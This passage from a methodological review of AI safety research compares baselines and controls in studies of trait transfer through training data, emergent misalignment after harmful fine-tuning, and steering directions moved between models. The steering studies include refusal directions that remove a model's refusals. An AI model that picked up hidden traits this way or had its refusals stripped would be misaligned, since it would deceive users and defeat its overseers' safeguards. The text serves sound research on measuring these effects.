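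The traits that beat the teacher's trait were often similar to it. In 508 cases, at least one came from the same group, such as a similar hue. After subtracting row and column effects, Zhao and Zhong found that traits in the same group gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 combinations of model, data and type of trait. A test that counts only the exact target therefore misses part of what the student acquired, as in the earlier experiment where students of a model that favoured Stalin named Lenin.

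Column effects were large early in training. After 43 training steps, blue, the untouched model's usual favourite colour, had become less likely under 29 of the 30 teachers, while most other colours had become more likely. A test of a single colour at that point would probably have shown apparent transfer, whichever colour the teacher preferred.

Which trait ranks first also depends on the scale. For the student of a vermilion-loving teacher, red gained about 10.9 nats, scarlet 6.2 and vermilion only 0.2. Yet scarlet was the most likely answer at the end, with 83% of the probability among the 30 colours, against 17% for red and 0.001% for vermilion. Zhao and Zhong compared the two scales for one Qwen model. After removing row and column effects and excluding the diagonal, they found that log gains and final probabilities had a correlation of 0.26 for colours, 0.31 for animals and 0.46 for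 cities. A claim that one trait leaks into another may therefore hold on one scale and not on the other.

This affects how to read Tang and colleagues' evidence that transfer between different Pythia models was specific to dogs. An animal that started at 0.1% could double in probability and stay within the 0.1-point limit they reported for other animals, so related animals may have gained more than it appears.

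### Cut-offs, filters and denominators

To calculate a rate, researchers must first decide which replies count. When a judge gives scores from 0 to 100, this means choosing a cut-off. Bakman and colleagues counted a reply as misaligned if it scored at least 70 for misalignment, and as coherent if it scored above 50 for coherence. When they varied the misalignment cut-off from 50 to 90, the rates changed, but the general pattern of an increase after fine-tuning remained.

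In other studies, the result may depend on the cut-off. If every control reply scores 55 and every treated reply scores 65, a cut-off of 60 gives a rise from 0% to 100%, while a cut-off of 70 gives no rise. Reporting the average score as well would show a modest shift of 10 points. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) discusses a similar argument about abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as models improve: accuracy can jump while the probability of the right answer climbs smoothly. But the paper also reports abrupt swings in behaviour during pretraining that remained when measured using probabilities. A sudden change is therefore a reason to check whether the cut-off produced it.

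Filtering out incoherent replies keeps gibberish from being counted as evidence of bad intentions, but it also shrinks the denominator, which can inflate the rate of misalignment. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent, misaligned replies out of 1,000 both before and after training, and that training makes half its replies incoherent. If the researcher divides by coherent replies only, the rate doubles from 10% to 20%. This is most likely to matter when the intervention is strong. When Bakman and colleagues steered models harder towards misalignment, the rate of misaligned replies generally rose and coherence eventually fell. Reporting how many replies the filter removed from the treated model and from the control would let readers see whether this had happened.

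The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Xu and colleagues tested four systems that choose between fixed options on 700 test items, and counted how often added text could flip a correct answer to a chosen wrong one. Their main figure is the share of initially correct answers that flipped. The table below also gives the flips as a share of all 700 items.

| System | Initially correct | Flipped | Share of initially correct | Share of all items | Flipped with probability of at least 0.7, share of initially correct |
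|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 508 | 312 | 61.4% | 44.6% | 45.1% |
| OpenSourceJev | 328 | 238 | 72.6% | 34.0% | 64.3% |
| Von | 328 | 240 | 73.2% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Plain Qwen | 285 | 185 | 64.9% | 26.4% | 60.4% |

Jev looks the most robust when added errors are divided by initially correct items and the least robust when they are divided by all items, because it had more correct answers to lose. Dividing by initially correct items is the right measure of how fragile a correct answer is, and dividing by all items is the right measure of how many errors an attacker could add to a system's work. Counting only wrong answers to which the system gives a probability of at least 0.7 changes the ranking again, moving Von from the highest share to the third highest.

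These rates also depend on the number of attempts, since an item counts as flipped if any of up to 64 additions worked. With a single addition aimed at the chosen wrong answer, the rate for Jev was 16.9% instead of 61.4%. Each rate also covers only the items that the system initially answered correctly, so the four rates are based on different sets of questions. A study of whether flips carry over from one system to another should therefore use only items that both systems initially answered correctly.

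## Which baseline to subtract

Nearly every measure of transfer includes a control rate, *c*. Researchers obtain it in different ways, from scoring the untouched model to training many additional models. The choice often changes the size of a reported effect, and can change its sign when the effect is small.

### What each baseline rules out

The table below lists the common baselines, roughly from the weakest to the strictest.

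| Baseline | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The untouched receiving model | The model behaved this way all along | Everything else the training did |
| Repeated sampling of the untouched model | Chance in the sampled replies | Everything else the training did |
| A student trained on data from a neutral source | Training on this kind of data has the same effect without the trait | Side effects of giving the source its trait |
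| A student of a placebo teacher | Fine-tuning the teacher on anything has the same effect | Differences between the two teachers' data in prompts or format |
| A harmless dataset with the same prompts and format | The topic or format caused the change | Chance differences between training runs |
| A noise floor from several harmless fine-tunes | The change is within the model's ordinary drift | Effects of the topic or format, if the harmless datasets don't share them |

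Repeated sampling means asking the untouched model the same questions again. If a model names dogs with probability *p*, and each batch contains *n* answers, the rates in two batches will differ by more than

*1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)*

only about one time in twenty. For a rate of 10%, this is 1.2 percentage points with 5,000 answers and 5.9 points with 200. A small batch can therefore produce an apparent change in a model that nobody has trained.

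Measuring the effect of the training itself requires another student. Training one on the original model's output, as in the owl experiment, works well when a prompt gives the teacher its preference. If the preference comes from fine-tuning instead, the fine-tuning may have side effects that show up in the teacher's data, such as the short sequences that Tang and colleagues' dog-loving teachers produced. A placebo teacher, like those in their bear experiment, receives similar fine-tuning on documents unrelated to the trait, so its data should show similar side effects.

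The order in the table is approximate. A noise floor built from harmless geography quizzes is a demanding test of whether a change is large enough to matter, but it is less useful for identifying the cause than a single control with matched prompts. The best design is a matched control repeated with several seeds, but few studies have the resources for it.

### Models that already agree

Some comparisons between models look impressive only because they lack even the weakest baseline. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked whether a model can write a description of itself that makes another model behave like it. They had ten models from nine labs write self-descriptions, put each description in the system prompt of other models, and gave the models 110 two-option questions. One question was whether a headline should use a memorable rounded figure or the exact figure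 with its decimals.

They scored how closely the reader's choices matched the author's on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that both models choose each option equally often on every question. After reading DeepSeek-V3's description of itself, GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.831. This might suggest that most of DeepSeek-V3's preferences had carried over. But GLM-4.5-Air had scored 0.886 with only a generic assistant prompt, so the description made the two models less alike:

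*gain = match with the description − match without it = 0.831 − 0.886 = −0.055*

The 95% interval for this gain runs from −0.099 to −0.015.

Unrelated models match at about 0.89 on average before reading anything, and individual pairs range from about 0.83 to 0.93. Ranking pairs by their final match would therefore mostly show which models were similar to begin with. Babu and colleagues included one pair with the same base model, which started out more alike than the average unrelated pair but gained no more from the descriptions. A researcher who looked only at the final scores could wrongly conclude that the shared base model had helped the description work.

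The top of the scale is 0.979, the agreement between a model's answers and those of a fresh copy of the same model. It is below 1 because the answers involve chance. A typical unrelated model scores 0.89, so the useful range is only about 0.09. The same version of one model, served by two different companies, gave the same majority answer on only 92.5% of questions. Researchers who used one provider before an intervention and another afterwards could therefore mistake the change of provider for an effect of the intervention.

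On average, the self-descriptions produced no gain. In every test with the description in the system prompt, the upper bound on the average gain was below 0.01. The test could have detected a gain, because listing the author's answers to all 110 questions in the prompt raised the match to between 0.955 and 0.960, roughly three-quarters of the way from a typical unrelated model to a copy of the author. A compact description could also produce a gain. When the researchers first gave the author an explicit set of preferences to follow, the description it then wrote produced a gain of 0.185, almost as large as the 0.198 from the instructions themselves. Part of the difference from ordinary self-descriptions may be that the assigned preferences left the readers more room to improve.

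A long system prompt can also change a model's choices regardless of its content, so Babu and colleagues compared the self-descriptions with unrelated prose of the same nominal length, on subjects such as ocean currents. When a model read its own description, its match with its earlier choices fell from 0.979 to 0.918. Unrelated prose lowered the match only modestly less, so much of the fall probably came from having a long text in the prompt rather than from what the description said.

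This disturbance can also hide a real effect. The receiving models' choices contained a small signal specific to the author of the description, but other changes outweighed it and moved them away from the author. Against a matched control, that signal would count as a small transfer, even though the receiving models ended up less like the author. Comparing against the untouched baseline instead tests whether the description is useful for making one model resemble another, and it is not.

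The format of a prompt can also create an apparent effect. In one version of the experiment, the researchers gave the receiving models a list of the author's choices with the chosen option always first, and the models seemed to move away from the author. Most of this shift may have been an artefact, since it shrank substantially when the researchers randomised the order and chose better source questions.

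### What "base" means in a test between families

Blank and colleagues' test between Qwen and OLMo is harder to interpret. They ran the number experiment with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from one family and a student from the other, then sampled 5,000 of the student's answers to 50 questions about its favourite animal.

| Teacher | Student | Animal | "Base" | After training | Change in points |
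|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Qwen | Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | −0.8 |
| OLMo | Qwen | Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | −4.9 |
| OLMo | Qwen | Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | −5.8 |
| Qwen | OLMo | Cat | 1.5% | 1.7% | +0.2 |
| Qwen | OLMo | Dog | 11.9% | 13.2% | +1.3 |
| Qwen | OLMo | Tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% | −5.1 |

They conclude that preferences do not transfer between the two models. That conclusion depends on what "base" means, which they do not define beside these figures. It almost certainly means the original model before any training. They use the word that way elsewhere, and the Qwen student's base rate for cats is also 2.0% in their experiment with a Qwen teacher, where a control student would have trained on different numbers.

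This makes the changes for dogs uninterpretable. The Qwen student's liking for dogs halved under a dog-loving OLMo teacher. The teacher's preference is a less plausible cause than the training on numbers itself, which could change how a model answers questions about animals whichever animal the teacher prefers. The tiger results support this explanation, since the rate fell by more than 5 points in both directions.

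If a Qwen student trained on neutral OLMo numbers would name dogs 2% of the time, then the dog-loving teacher raised the rate by 3.2 points, even though the table shows a fall of 4.9 points. If that student would name dogs 8% of the time, the teacher lowered the rate by 2.8 points. We can't tell from the table which rate is closer to the truth.

The rise in the OLMo student is equally ambiguous. If number training lowers the rate for every common animal by about 5 points, as it may have done for tigers, the control rate for dogs would be about 7% and the transfer about 6 points. But a student names only one animal per answer, so some answers that used to be "tiger" may now be "dog" for reasons unrelated to the teacher. The control rate could then be above 13.2%, and the transfer would be negative. The rise could also be due to chance. The student's 95% interval, from 12.3% to 14.2%, lies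 just above 11.9%, but it does not include the sampling error in the 11.9%. If that figure also came from 5,000 answers, sampling error alone would produce a difference of 1.3 points or more, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

Even with only the untouched baseline, the table shows that transfer is far stronger between copies of Qwen than between model families, though it can't show that transfer between families is zero. A control student can't name an animal less than 0% of the time, so transfer can't be larger than the treated student's final rate. That limits transfer between families to 5.2 points for dogs in the Qwen student, 13.2 points for dogs in the OLMo student, and less than 2 points for cats in both. With a Qwen teacher and a Qwen student, the rate of naming cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. Even if number training alone would have changed the starting rate by several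 points, most of this rise would remain.

Each student needs its own control, because the effect of the training itself may differ even between sizes of the same model. When Blank and colleagues trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on numbers generated by the 7-billion-parameter model that favoured cats, the rate of naming cats rose by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points in three of them and fell from 8.2% to 4.5% in the 3-billion-parameter model.

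They did train students on neutral numbers for their steering-vector analysis, but they report only how those students' activations changed, not which animals they named. The cat and tiger students may provide a baseline without further training. All the students answered questions about their favourite animal, so counting these students' answers should show how often a student of the same teacher model says "dog" when the teacher was not prompted to love dogs.

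### Harmless data with the same prompts

When a behaviour comes from a dataset, researchers can make a control dataset by keeping the prompts and replacing the bad answers with good ones. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, did this for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, including incorrect legal and financial advice. Twelve of the datasets had a control. They tested the models for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and helping with weapons of mass destruction. They left out test questions on the same topic as the training data, because a model trained on bad legal advice would be expected to give bad legal advice.

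The untouched models misbehave at different rates, so the researchers divide each change by the room left for it to increase:

*shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)*

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. Averaged over the eight behaviours, the shift was 0.229 larger for the harmful datasets than for their controls, with gaps ranging from 0.063 for weapons to 0.543 for deception. The average shift over all 104 controls (one per model and dataset) was −0.023, so harmless training on the same topics did not generally make the models misbehave. Loss of ability is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The harmful datasets lowered the models' scores on ability tests by 1.36 points on average, while the controls raised them by 0.14.

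Mistral's Ministral-3-14B had a shift of 0.275 after training on secure code, whereas no other control exceeded 0.090. This was larger than Qwen3-8B's average shift of 0.236 after training on the 13 harmful datasets. A researcher who compared Ministral only with the original model could report substantial emergent misalignment from secure code.

This was also the only kind of control without matched prompts. The secure-code dataset shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure one. Domingues and colleagues suggest that training on code in general may account for part of Ministral's shift. Ministral's other 12 controls stayed below 0.090, so the shift can't be a general weakness of the model under fine-tuning. The other seven models also stayed below that level after training on secure code, so secure code doesn't usually have this effect. The shift could be particular to Ministral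 and code, or it could come from an unlucky training run, and one seed per combination isn't enough to tell which.

The case also shows why the average control is a poor substitute for the matching one. The control shifts had a standard deviation of 0.063, so 0.275 is almost five standard deviations above their average. Subtracting the average control from Ministral's insecure-code result would barely reduce this problem.

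The benchmark's main ranking of models nevertheless uses the untouched baseline, so it doesn't subtract the effect of harmless training on each model. Ministral ranks first, with an average shift of 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 points on the ability tests, and Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that part of its score may reflect this loss. The controls still make it reasonable to believe that harmful answers caused most of the misbehaviour across the benchmark.

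### A noise floor from several harmless runs

A single control can give an unusual result, so another approach is to fine-tune a model on several harmless datasets and measure how much its behaviour changes. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict, before training, whether a dataset would make a model misbehave in a particular way. They needed such a baseline to decide how large a change should count when scoring their predictions. They tested 16 kinds of misbehaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions each, sampling 20 answers per question.

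Their rule has two parts. The increase in bad answers has to be statistically significant when they compare the same questions before and after fine-tuning. It also has to exceed a floor calculated separately for each model and kind of misbehaviour:

*floor = μ + Kσ*

Here *μ* is the average change after six harmless fine-tunes on factual questions about subjects such as astronomy and music theory, and *σ* is the standard deviation of those changes. Suppose the six changes are 0.5, 1.0, −0.5, 1.5, 0 and 0.5 percentage points. Then *μ* is 0.5 and *σ* is about 0.7, so with *K* = 2 the floor is 1.9 points. An increase of 1.5 points would not count, even if it were highly significant, because harmless training produced one just as large.

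Significance alone is too easy to achieve with this many questions. Chen and colleagues found that an increase of half a percentage point could be significant. To choose *K* for each model, they calculated the floor from three of six harmless datasets and counted false alarms on the other three. They repeated this for all 20 possible splits and took the smallest *K* that kept false alarms to 5% or less on average.

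With only six runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, assuming the changes follow a normal distribution. Choosing *K* from held-out datasets offsets some of this uncertainty. Another weakness is that in very stable models the floor is close to zero, so tiny increases can count as positive results. Among the positive results from data that was not meant to be harmless, 15% were increases of less than one percentage point. These may be real, but most users would never notice them. The researchers checked that their conclusions about forecasting did not depend on these small increases.

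The harmless datasets also consist of factual questions and answers, while some of the harmful ones contain tutoring sessions or business advice. If a change in style affected the multiple-choice answers, the floor would not account for it. The rule determines only whether a change counts. A researcher who wants to know how much the harmful data added would still have to subtract the average drift, *μ*, from the reported change.

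The project also tested whether results on some models help predict results on others. The researchers showed frontier language models a table of how weaker models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same dataset, and asked them to predict the result for a stronger model. A simple statistical model based mainly on an AI's reading of the dataset predicted better than both the frontier models and a majority vote among other models trained on the same data. Its AUROC was 0.801, meaning that it gave a real case of misbehaviour a higher probability than a non-case about 80% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

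This is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes to test a dataset on a cheap model and apply the result to an expensive one. Results on other models may still be useful, since the statistical model also used how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared across weaker models trained on other datasets. The noise floors also complicate the comparison. An increase of 1.5 points can count as misbehaviour in a stable model and as drift in an unstable one, so two models can receive different labels even when the data changed them by the same amount.

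### The case against strict controls

Strict controls require extra training runs. Domingues and colleagues trained 104 control models, as many as they trained on harmful data, and used one seed for each because several seeds would have required much more computing. Without the controls, they could have run every harmful dataset twice on the same budget and measured how much the results vary by chance. Chen and colleagues did not tell their forecasters the numerical floor because a developer would need six extra training runs to calculate it, and forecasting was meant to avoid training runs.

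The expense is easiest to justify where the effect is only a few points, as in most results between model families.

A more difficult objection is that the control may itself carry the trait. An unmodified Qwen model names dogs in 10.1% of its answers, so a "neutral" Qwen teacher already has some preference for dogs. Suppose the numbers it generates raise another model's rate of naming dogs by 3 percentage points, entirely because of this existing preference, and numbers from a Qwen teacher with an added preference for dogs raise it by 8. Subtracting the control gives 5 points, which correctly measures the effect of the added preference. But all 8 points came from a preference for dogs, and a developer deciding whether to train on Qwen's outputs needs to know the total.

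Harmless datasets can have the same problem. Chen and colleagues used their forecasting method to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations, although the examples had already passed content moderation. Models trained on the remaining data gave fewer bad answers in the multiple-choice tests than models trained on the full sample. The evidence is weak, because comparisons with randomly deleting the same number of examples gave mixed results, and conversations with the models showed no clear benefit. But if ordinary data does contain a little of the behaviour under study, using it as a control will understate transfer, and using it to set a noise floor will make real effects easier to miss.

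Control data can also teach a model the opposite trait. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, harmful data raised deception by 0.429 relative to the untouched model, while the matched controls lowered it by 0.114. The good answers in the controls seem to have made the models more honest. About a fifth of the 0.543 gap between treated and control models therefore comes from the benefit of good answers, and someone who wants to know only how much damage the bad answers did could reasonably prefer the 0.429 figure. Both figures are valid, but readers can choose between them only if a study publishes the untouched score as well as the control and treated scores.

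## Whether a direction found in one model controls another

When a behaviour passes through training data, a student trained on matched harmless data can serve as the control. Researchers can also add a direction from one model's activations to another's, without training either model. The control is then a different direction of the same length, because adding almost any large enough vector changes a model's behaviour. The early reports of success lacked this control, and later results that include it are less clear.

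### Finding a direction and mapping it

Let *h(x)* be a layer's activation for a text *x*, typically a few thousand numbers. The refusal directions described earlier are difference-in-means directions, and the same formula works for other behaviours:

*v = average h(x) with the behaviour − average h(x) without it*

Steering adds this direction to the activations while the model runs:

*h′ = h + α v*

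The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour. Many researchers first rescale *v* to length one so that a given *α* produces a push of the same size for every direction.

The numbers in one model's activations don't correspond to those in another's, which is part of why Blank and colleagues expect subliminal learning to be weak between unrelated models. To bridge the gap, researchers run models A and B on the same texts and fit a matrix *W* and an offset *b*:

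*h_B(x) ≈ W h_A(x) + b*

A direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels, and the mapped direction is

*v_B = W v_A*

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a different rule for probes. A probe is a linear classifier that detects a property in the activations *h* by computing a score *w · h*. To use A's probe on B, a researcher has to map B's activations into A's space with a matrix *M*. The score is then *w_A · (M h_B)*, which equals *(Mᵀ w_A) · h_B*, so the probe for B is *Mᵀ w_A*. Mapping the probe from A to B with *W*, as if it were a steering direction, generally gives the wrong vector.

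### Evidence that directions transfer

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) transferred directions between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They found a refusal direction in one model from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests, mapped it to the other model, and had GPT-4.1 judge the steered model's replies to harmful requests. The mapped direction removed refusals about as well as the receiving model's own direction, whether it came from the smaller or the larger model. They also compared it with no steering, but not with a random direction. The result is still reasonable evidence of transfer, because steering with a random direction would be more likely to garble the replies than to turn refusals into harmful answers. However, each point on their curves averages only 15 replies.

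Their other test is weaker. They gave the 9-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions, steered it with either its own direction or the mapped one, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. The two sets of scores were highly correlated across questions on most tasks. But with no steering the two sets would be identical, so weak steering in any direction would leave the correlation high. Correlating the changes in scores from the unsteered model would be a better test.

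The published formula for mapping a direction from model A to model B, *v_B = W v_A + b*, includes the offset *b*. If *b* is large, every mapped direction contains the same large component. Mapping a random source direction with the same formula would show whether this mattered.

Bello and colleagues contrast their work with a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. That study mainly used a nonlinear map, and its results for maps like the one above were mixed or negative. It also trained the map on the texts used to find the directions, which makes success easier. If a linear map fits those texts well, it turns A's average for each group into B's average for the same group, so the mapped direction will be close to the one found directly in B. The map has then learned the behaviour from B, and A contributes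 little.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried the harder case of two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A crosscoder is a network that learns a dictionary of features for two models at once, in which each shared feature has a direction in both. They took Llama's direction for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), found the ten shared features most similar to it, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen:

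*v_B = Σ wᵢ dᵢᴮ / Σ wᵢ*

Here *dᵢᴮ* is feature *i*'s direction in Qwen, and *wᵢ* is the cosine similarity between its Llama direction and the sycophancy direction. Steering Qwen along *v_B* made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. The researchers also checked that the dictionary did not already contain the sycophancy direction, and found no feature with a similarity to it above 0.38.

As Syed points out, the researchers did not test random or orthogonal directions. The direction they used in Qwen blends ten Qwen features that only partly resemble Llama's sycophancy, so one or two of those features might also explain the result by making Qwen flattering on their own. The researchers also mapped directions for "evil" and for making things up, so they could check whether those make Qwen equally sycophantic.

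### Random directions are an easy control

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, did include random directions. They transferred directions from smaller to larger models of the same family to change how often the larger model proposes harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job applicants who attended public school. They fitted the map between the models on harmless inputs only, so it could not learn the behaviour from the receiving model. The table shows the change in the rate of harmful calls, in percentage points.

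| Receiving model | Mapped direction, to increase | Its own direction, to increase | Mapped direction, to decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | not tested |
| Ministral-3-14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 |

(The researchers chose the strength separately for each direction, so the columns do not compare pushes of equal size.)

Random directions at the same layer and strength changed these rates by at most 1.6 points, so the large effects in Qwen and Llama seem to depend on the direction chosen. The researchers also computed a direction after shuffling the labels that recorded which requests had led to harmful calls. In Llama-3.1-70B, this direction raised the rate by 46.5 points, more than the real one did, so correct labels were evidently not needed for an effect of that size.

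The two controls give different results because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model uses. A direction built from real activations, even with the wrong labels, follows something that varies when the model processes real requests. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a similar pattern within single models. In Qwen, a direction meant to make the model do a particular task had an effect of 0.54, against 0.18 for a random direction of equal length, but three other meaningful directions had larger effects, of 0.61 to 0.67. In Llama, the intended direction scored 0.82 and no alternative exceeded 0.09. A researcher who compared the intended direction only with a random one would have concluded that steering was specific in both models.

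A study needs many shuffled directions because any one of them can resemble the real direction by chance. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which steers within single models, uses 20 random and 20 shuffled directions at each setting. It also adjusts the strength of other random directions until they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does. This tests whether the real direction affects its target more than an equally disruptive one would. A study of transfer between models also needs a control for the map between them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) includes a control that pairs one model's concepts with the wrong concepts in the other.

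### Probes transfer more easily

Detecting a behaviour is easier than controlling it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 lines. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models trained from that base: a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own chat model. He needed no map between models because both of the later models started from the base model's weights.

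The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, where their AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts. Yet the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the rotation alone determined the loss, a probe would keep a share *cos θ* of the separation between the two classes, or 82% to 86% in the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%. A probe measures only movement along its own direction, so any part of the rotation perpendicular to it has no effect.

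Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". In the distilled models, these directions rotated about as much as the safety direction. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will still work, or to what distillation did to safety in particular.

It is less clear what the probes detect. The training prompts used the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, for example asking how to kill a computer process or a person. On these prompts, the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a classifier that used only the text. On the separate set, their lead fell to 0.03 to 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Some of what carried over is probably an ability to recognise alarming language, which one would expect any language model to have.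 Tsatsos did not test whether the directions could change the models' behaviour.

### Syed's test across four families

Syed tested both detection and control across model families. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B on the same set of roughly 6,000 examples of insecure code. Before training, each model put code in 4 of its 115 replies. After training, they did so in 76, 43, 72 and 50 replies, respectively. He found each model's direction by subtracting the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's, using the last layer and the last token of each prompt. He then subtracted this direction at several strengths and kept the best result.

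Each direction also had three controls of the same length: a random direction, an orthogonal one (perpendicular to the real direction), and one from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. A control passed if it achieved less than half of the real direction's reduction:

*reduction from the control < 0.5 × reduction from the real direction*

The direction mapped from Gemma to Qwen removed code from 43 replies, so a random direction would have to remove it from 21 or fewer. The table shows the four tests within a model and the six tests between models that had an effect.

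| Direction from | Applied to | Before | After | Reduction | Random | Orthogonal | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 70 | 32 | 38 | pass | pass | pass |
| Llama | Llama | 83 | 32 | 51 | pass | pass | pass |
| Ministral | Ministral | 55 | 17 | 38 | pass | pass | pass |
| Gemma | Gemma | 49 | 28 | 21 | fail | pass | pass |
| Qwen | Llama | 79 | 33 | 46 | fail | fail | fail |
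| Gemma | Qwen | 70 | 27 | 43 | fail | pass | fail |
| Qwen | Ministral | 55 | 30 | 25 | fail | fail | pass |
| Gemma | Llama | 79 | 56 | 23 | fail | fail | fail |
| Gemma | Ministral | 55 | 35 | 20 | fail | fail | fail |
| Ministral | Llama | 82 | 69 | 13 | fail | fail | fail |

Within a model, the directions removed code from between 21 and 51 replies, and every control passed in three of the four models. In the fourth, Gemma, the random control failed with the default seed but passed with three other seeds. Between models, the directions removed code from between 13 and 46 replies in six of the twelve pairings, but all six failed the random control and most also failed the other two controls. The remaining six pairings had essentially no effect.

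Syed concludes that directions within a model are specific, but that directions mapped between models have a real effect that does not depend on the direction. In the Gemma-to-Qwen case, at least 22 of the 43 replies would have lost their code under a push in a random direction, so at most 21 can be attributed to Gemma's direction. The exact number is unknown because Syed reports only whether each of these controls passed. A control that reached 55% of the real effect would count as a failure, just like one that reached 100%, even though it would leave a fair amount of transfer.

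Syed's results also show that a direction can detect a difference between models well but have little effect on behaviour. Ministral's mapped direction distinguished the original Qwen model's activations from the fine-tuned model's with 85% accuracy but removed code from only one reply. Gemma's was less accurate, at 77%, but removed code from 43 replies.

### Weaknesses in Syed's study

The within-model controls suggest that the failures between models may be partly due to the length of the directions. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, a random direction as long as the model's own direction removed code from at most 2 replies. In the same Qwen model, a random direction as long as Gemma's mapped direction removed code from at least 22. Since both directions were random, the most likely explanation is that Gemma's mapped direction was longer than Qwen's own. Syed's steering formula does not rescale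 directions to a common length, so a direction that gets longer when mapped steers the model more strongly.

If so, the two kinds of test are not comparable. Random pushes at the length of Qwen's own direction do almost nothing, so any effect of Gemma's direction at that length would have been specific to that direction, though it might have had no effect. A test at several fixed lengths would show which. Syed describes Gemma and Qwen as good "donors" and Llama as a poor one, but this could also reflect the lengths of their directions after mapping. In five of the six failed pairings the count did not change at all, as expected if the push was too weak to alter any reply.

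Where Syed intervened may also matter. No later layer uses the last layer's output, so changing that output at the end of the prompt directly affects only the first token of the reply. If a model trained on code starts its reply with a code marker, any change large enough to replace that token could lead to ordinary prose. This would explain why random directions work so well, and the result would then be little evidence about whether the models represent misalignment in similar ways.

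The measure makes this problem worse. Syed used a pattern-matching program to count replies that contained code or mentioned insecure programming. It agreed with his own labels on all 60 replies he checked, so it counts code accurately. But code in a reply is a narrow proxy for misalignment. The program would count a harmless snippet given in answer to a question about power, but miss a plain-English recommendation to poison a rival. Random pushes might be much less effective at removing harmful advice than at removing code. Fifteen of the prompts are also in a category labelled "coding", where code may be a good answer, though these account for only 5 or 6 of the replies counted for each model.

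The counts are also noisy. Without any steering, the same fine-tuned Llama model gave totals of 72, 79, 82 and 83 in different parts of the study. Steering with Ministral's direction reduced the total by 13, which is not much more than the range of 11 across those unsteered totals. Syed's rule required a reduction of only 2 to call an effect causal.

The secure-code control gave the strangest result. Syed fine-tuned another copy of Qwen on secure code and compared its activations with the original model's. The separation was 50.0%, exactly what guessing would give, and the effect size was 0.0. For the insecure-code model, the separation was 99.6% and the effect size was 95.5. Syed takes this as proof that the direction reflects the insecure content and not fine-tuning in general.

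A trained model seems unlikely to score 0.0. Along a difference-in-means direction, the gap between the two groups' averages equals the length of the direction, so it is zero only if the averages are identical. The effect size is this gap divided by the spread of the activations, and it rounds to 0.0 only if it is less than 0.05. If the score is correct, training on secure code moved Qwen's activations, relative to their spread, almost 2,000 times less than training on insecure code with the same settings. But Domingues and colleagues found that secure code could noticeably change how a model behaves.

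The secure-code weights may not have been switched on during the measurement. The original model would then have been compared with itself, which would explain the values of exactly 50.0% and 0.0. Counting the code in the secure-code model's replies would be an easy way to check. Until someone repeats this control, the 99.6% may reflect only that Qwen had been fine-tuned. The random and orthogonal controls do not depend on the secure-code control, so the finding that mapped directions were not specific at the lengths tested still holds.

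### Accurate maps that did not help

A map between two models' activations can also fit closely and still be useless. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried to transfer the contents of one model's activations to another, rather than a general direction. They had Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M read a question requiring several steps of reasoning, then translated the smaller model's activations and inserted them into the larger model as it answered. The translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own.

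| What the larger model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| A text message from the smaller model | 8.3% |
| A small amount of the translated activations, added | 9.3% |
| Translated activations in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |
| Random activations of the normal length | 0.0% |

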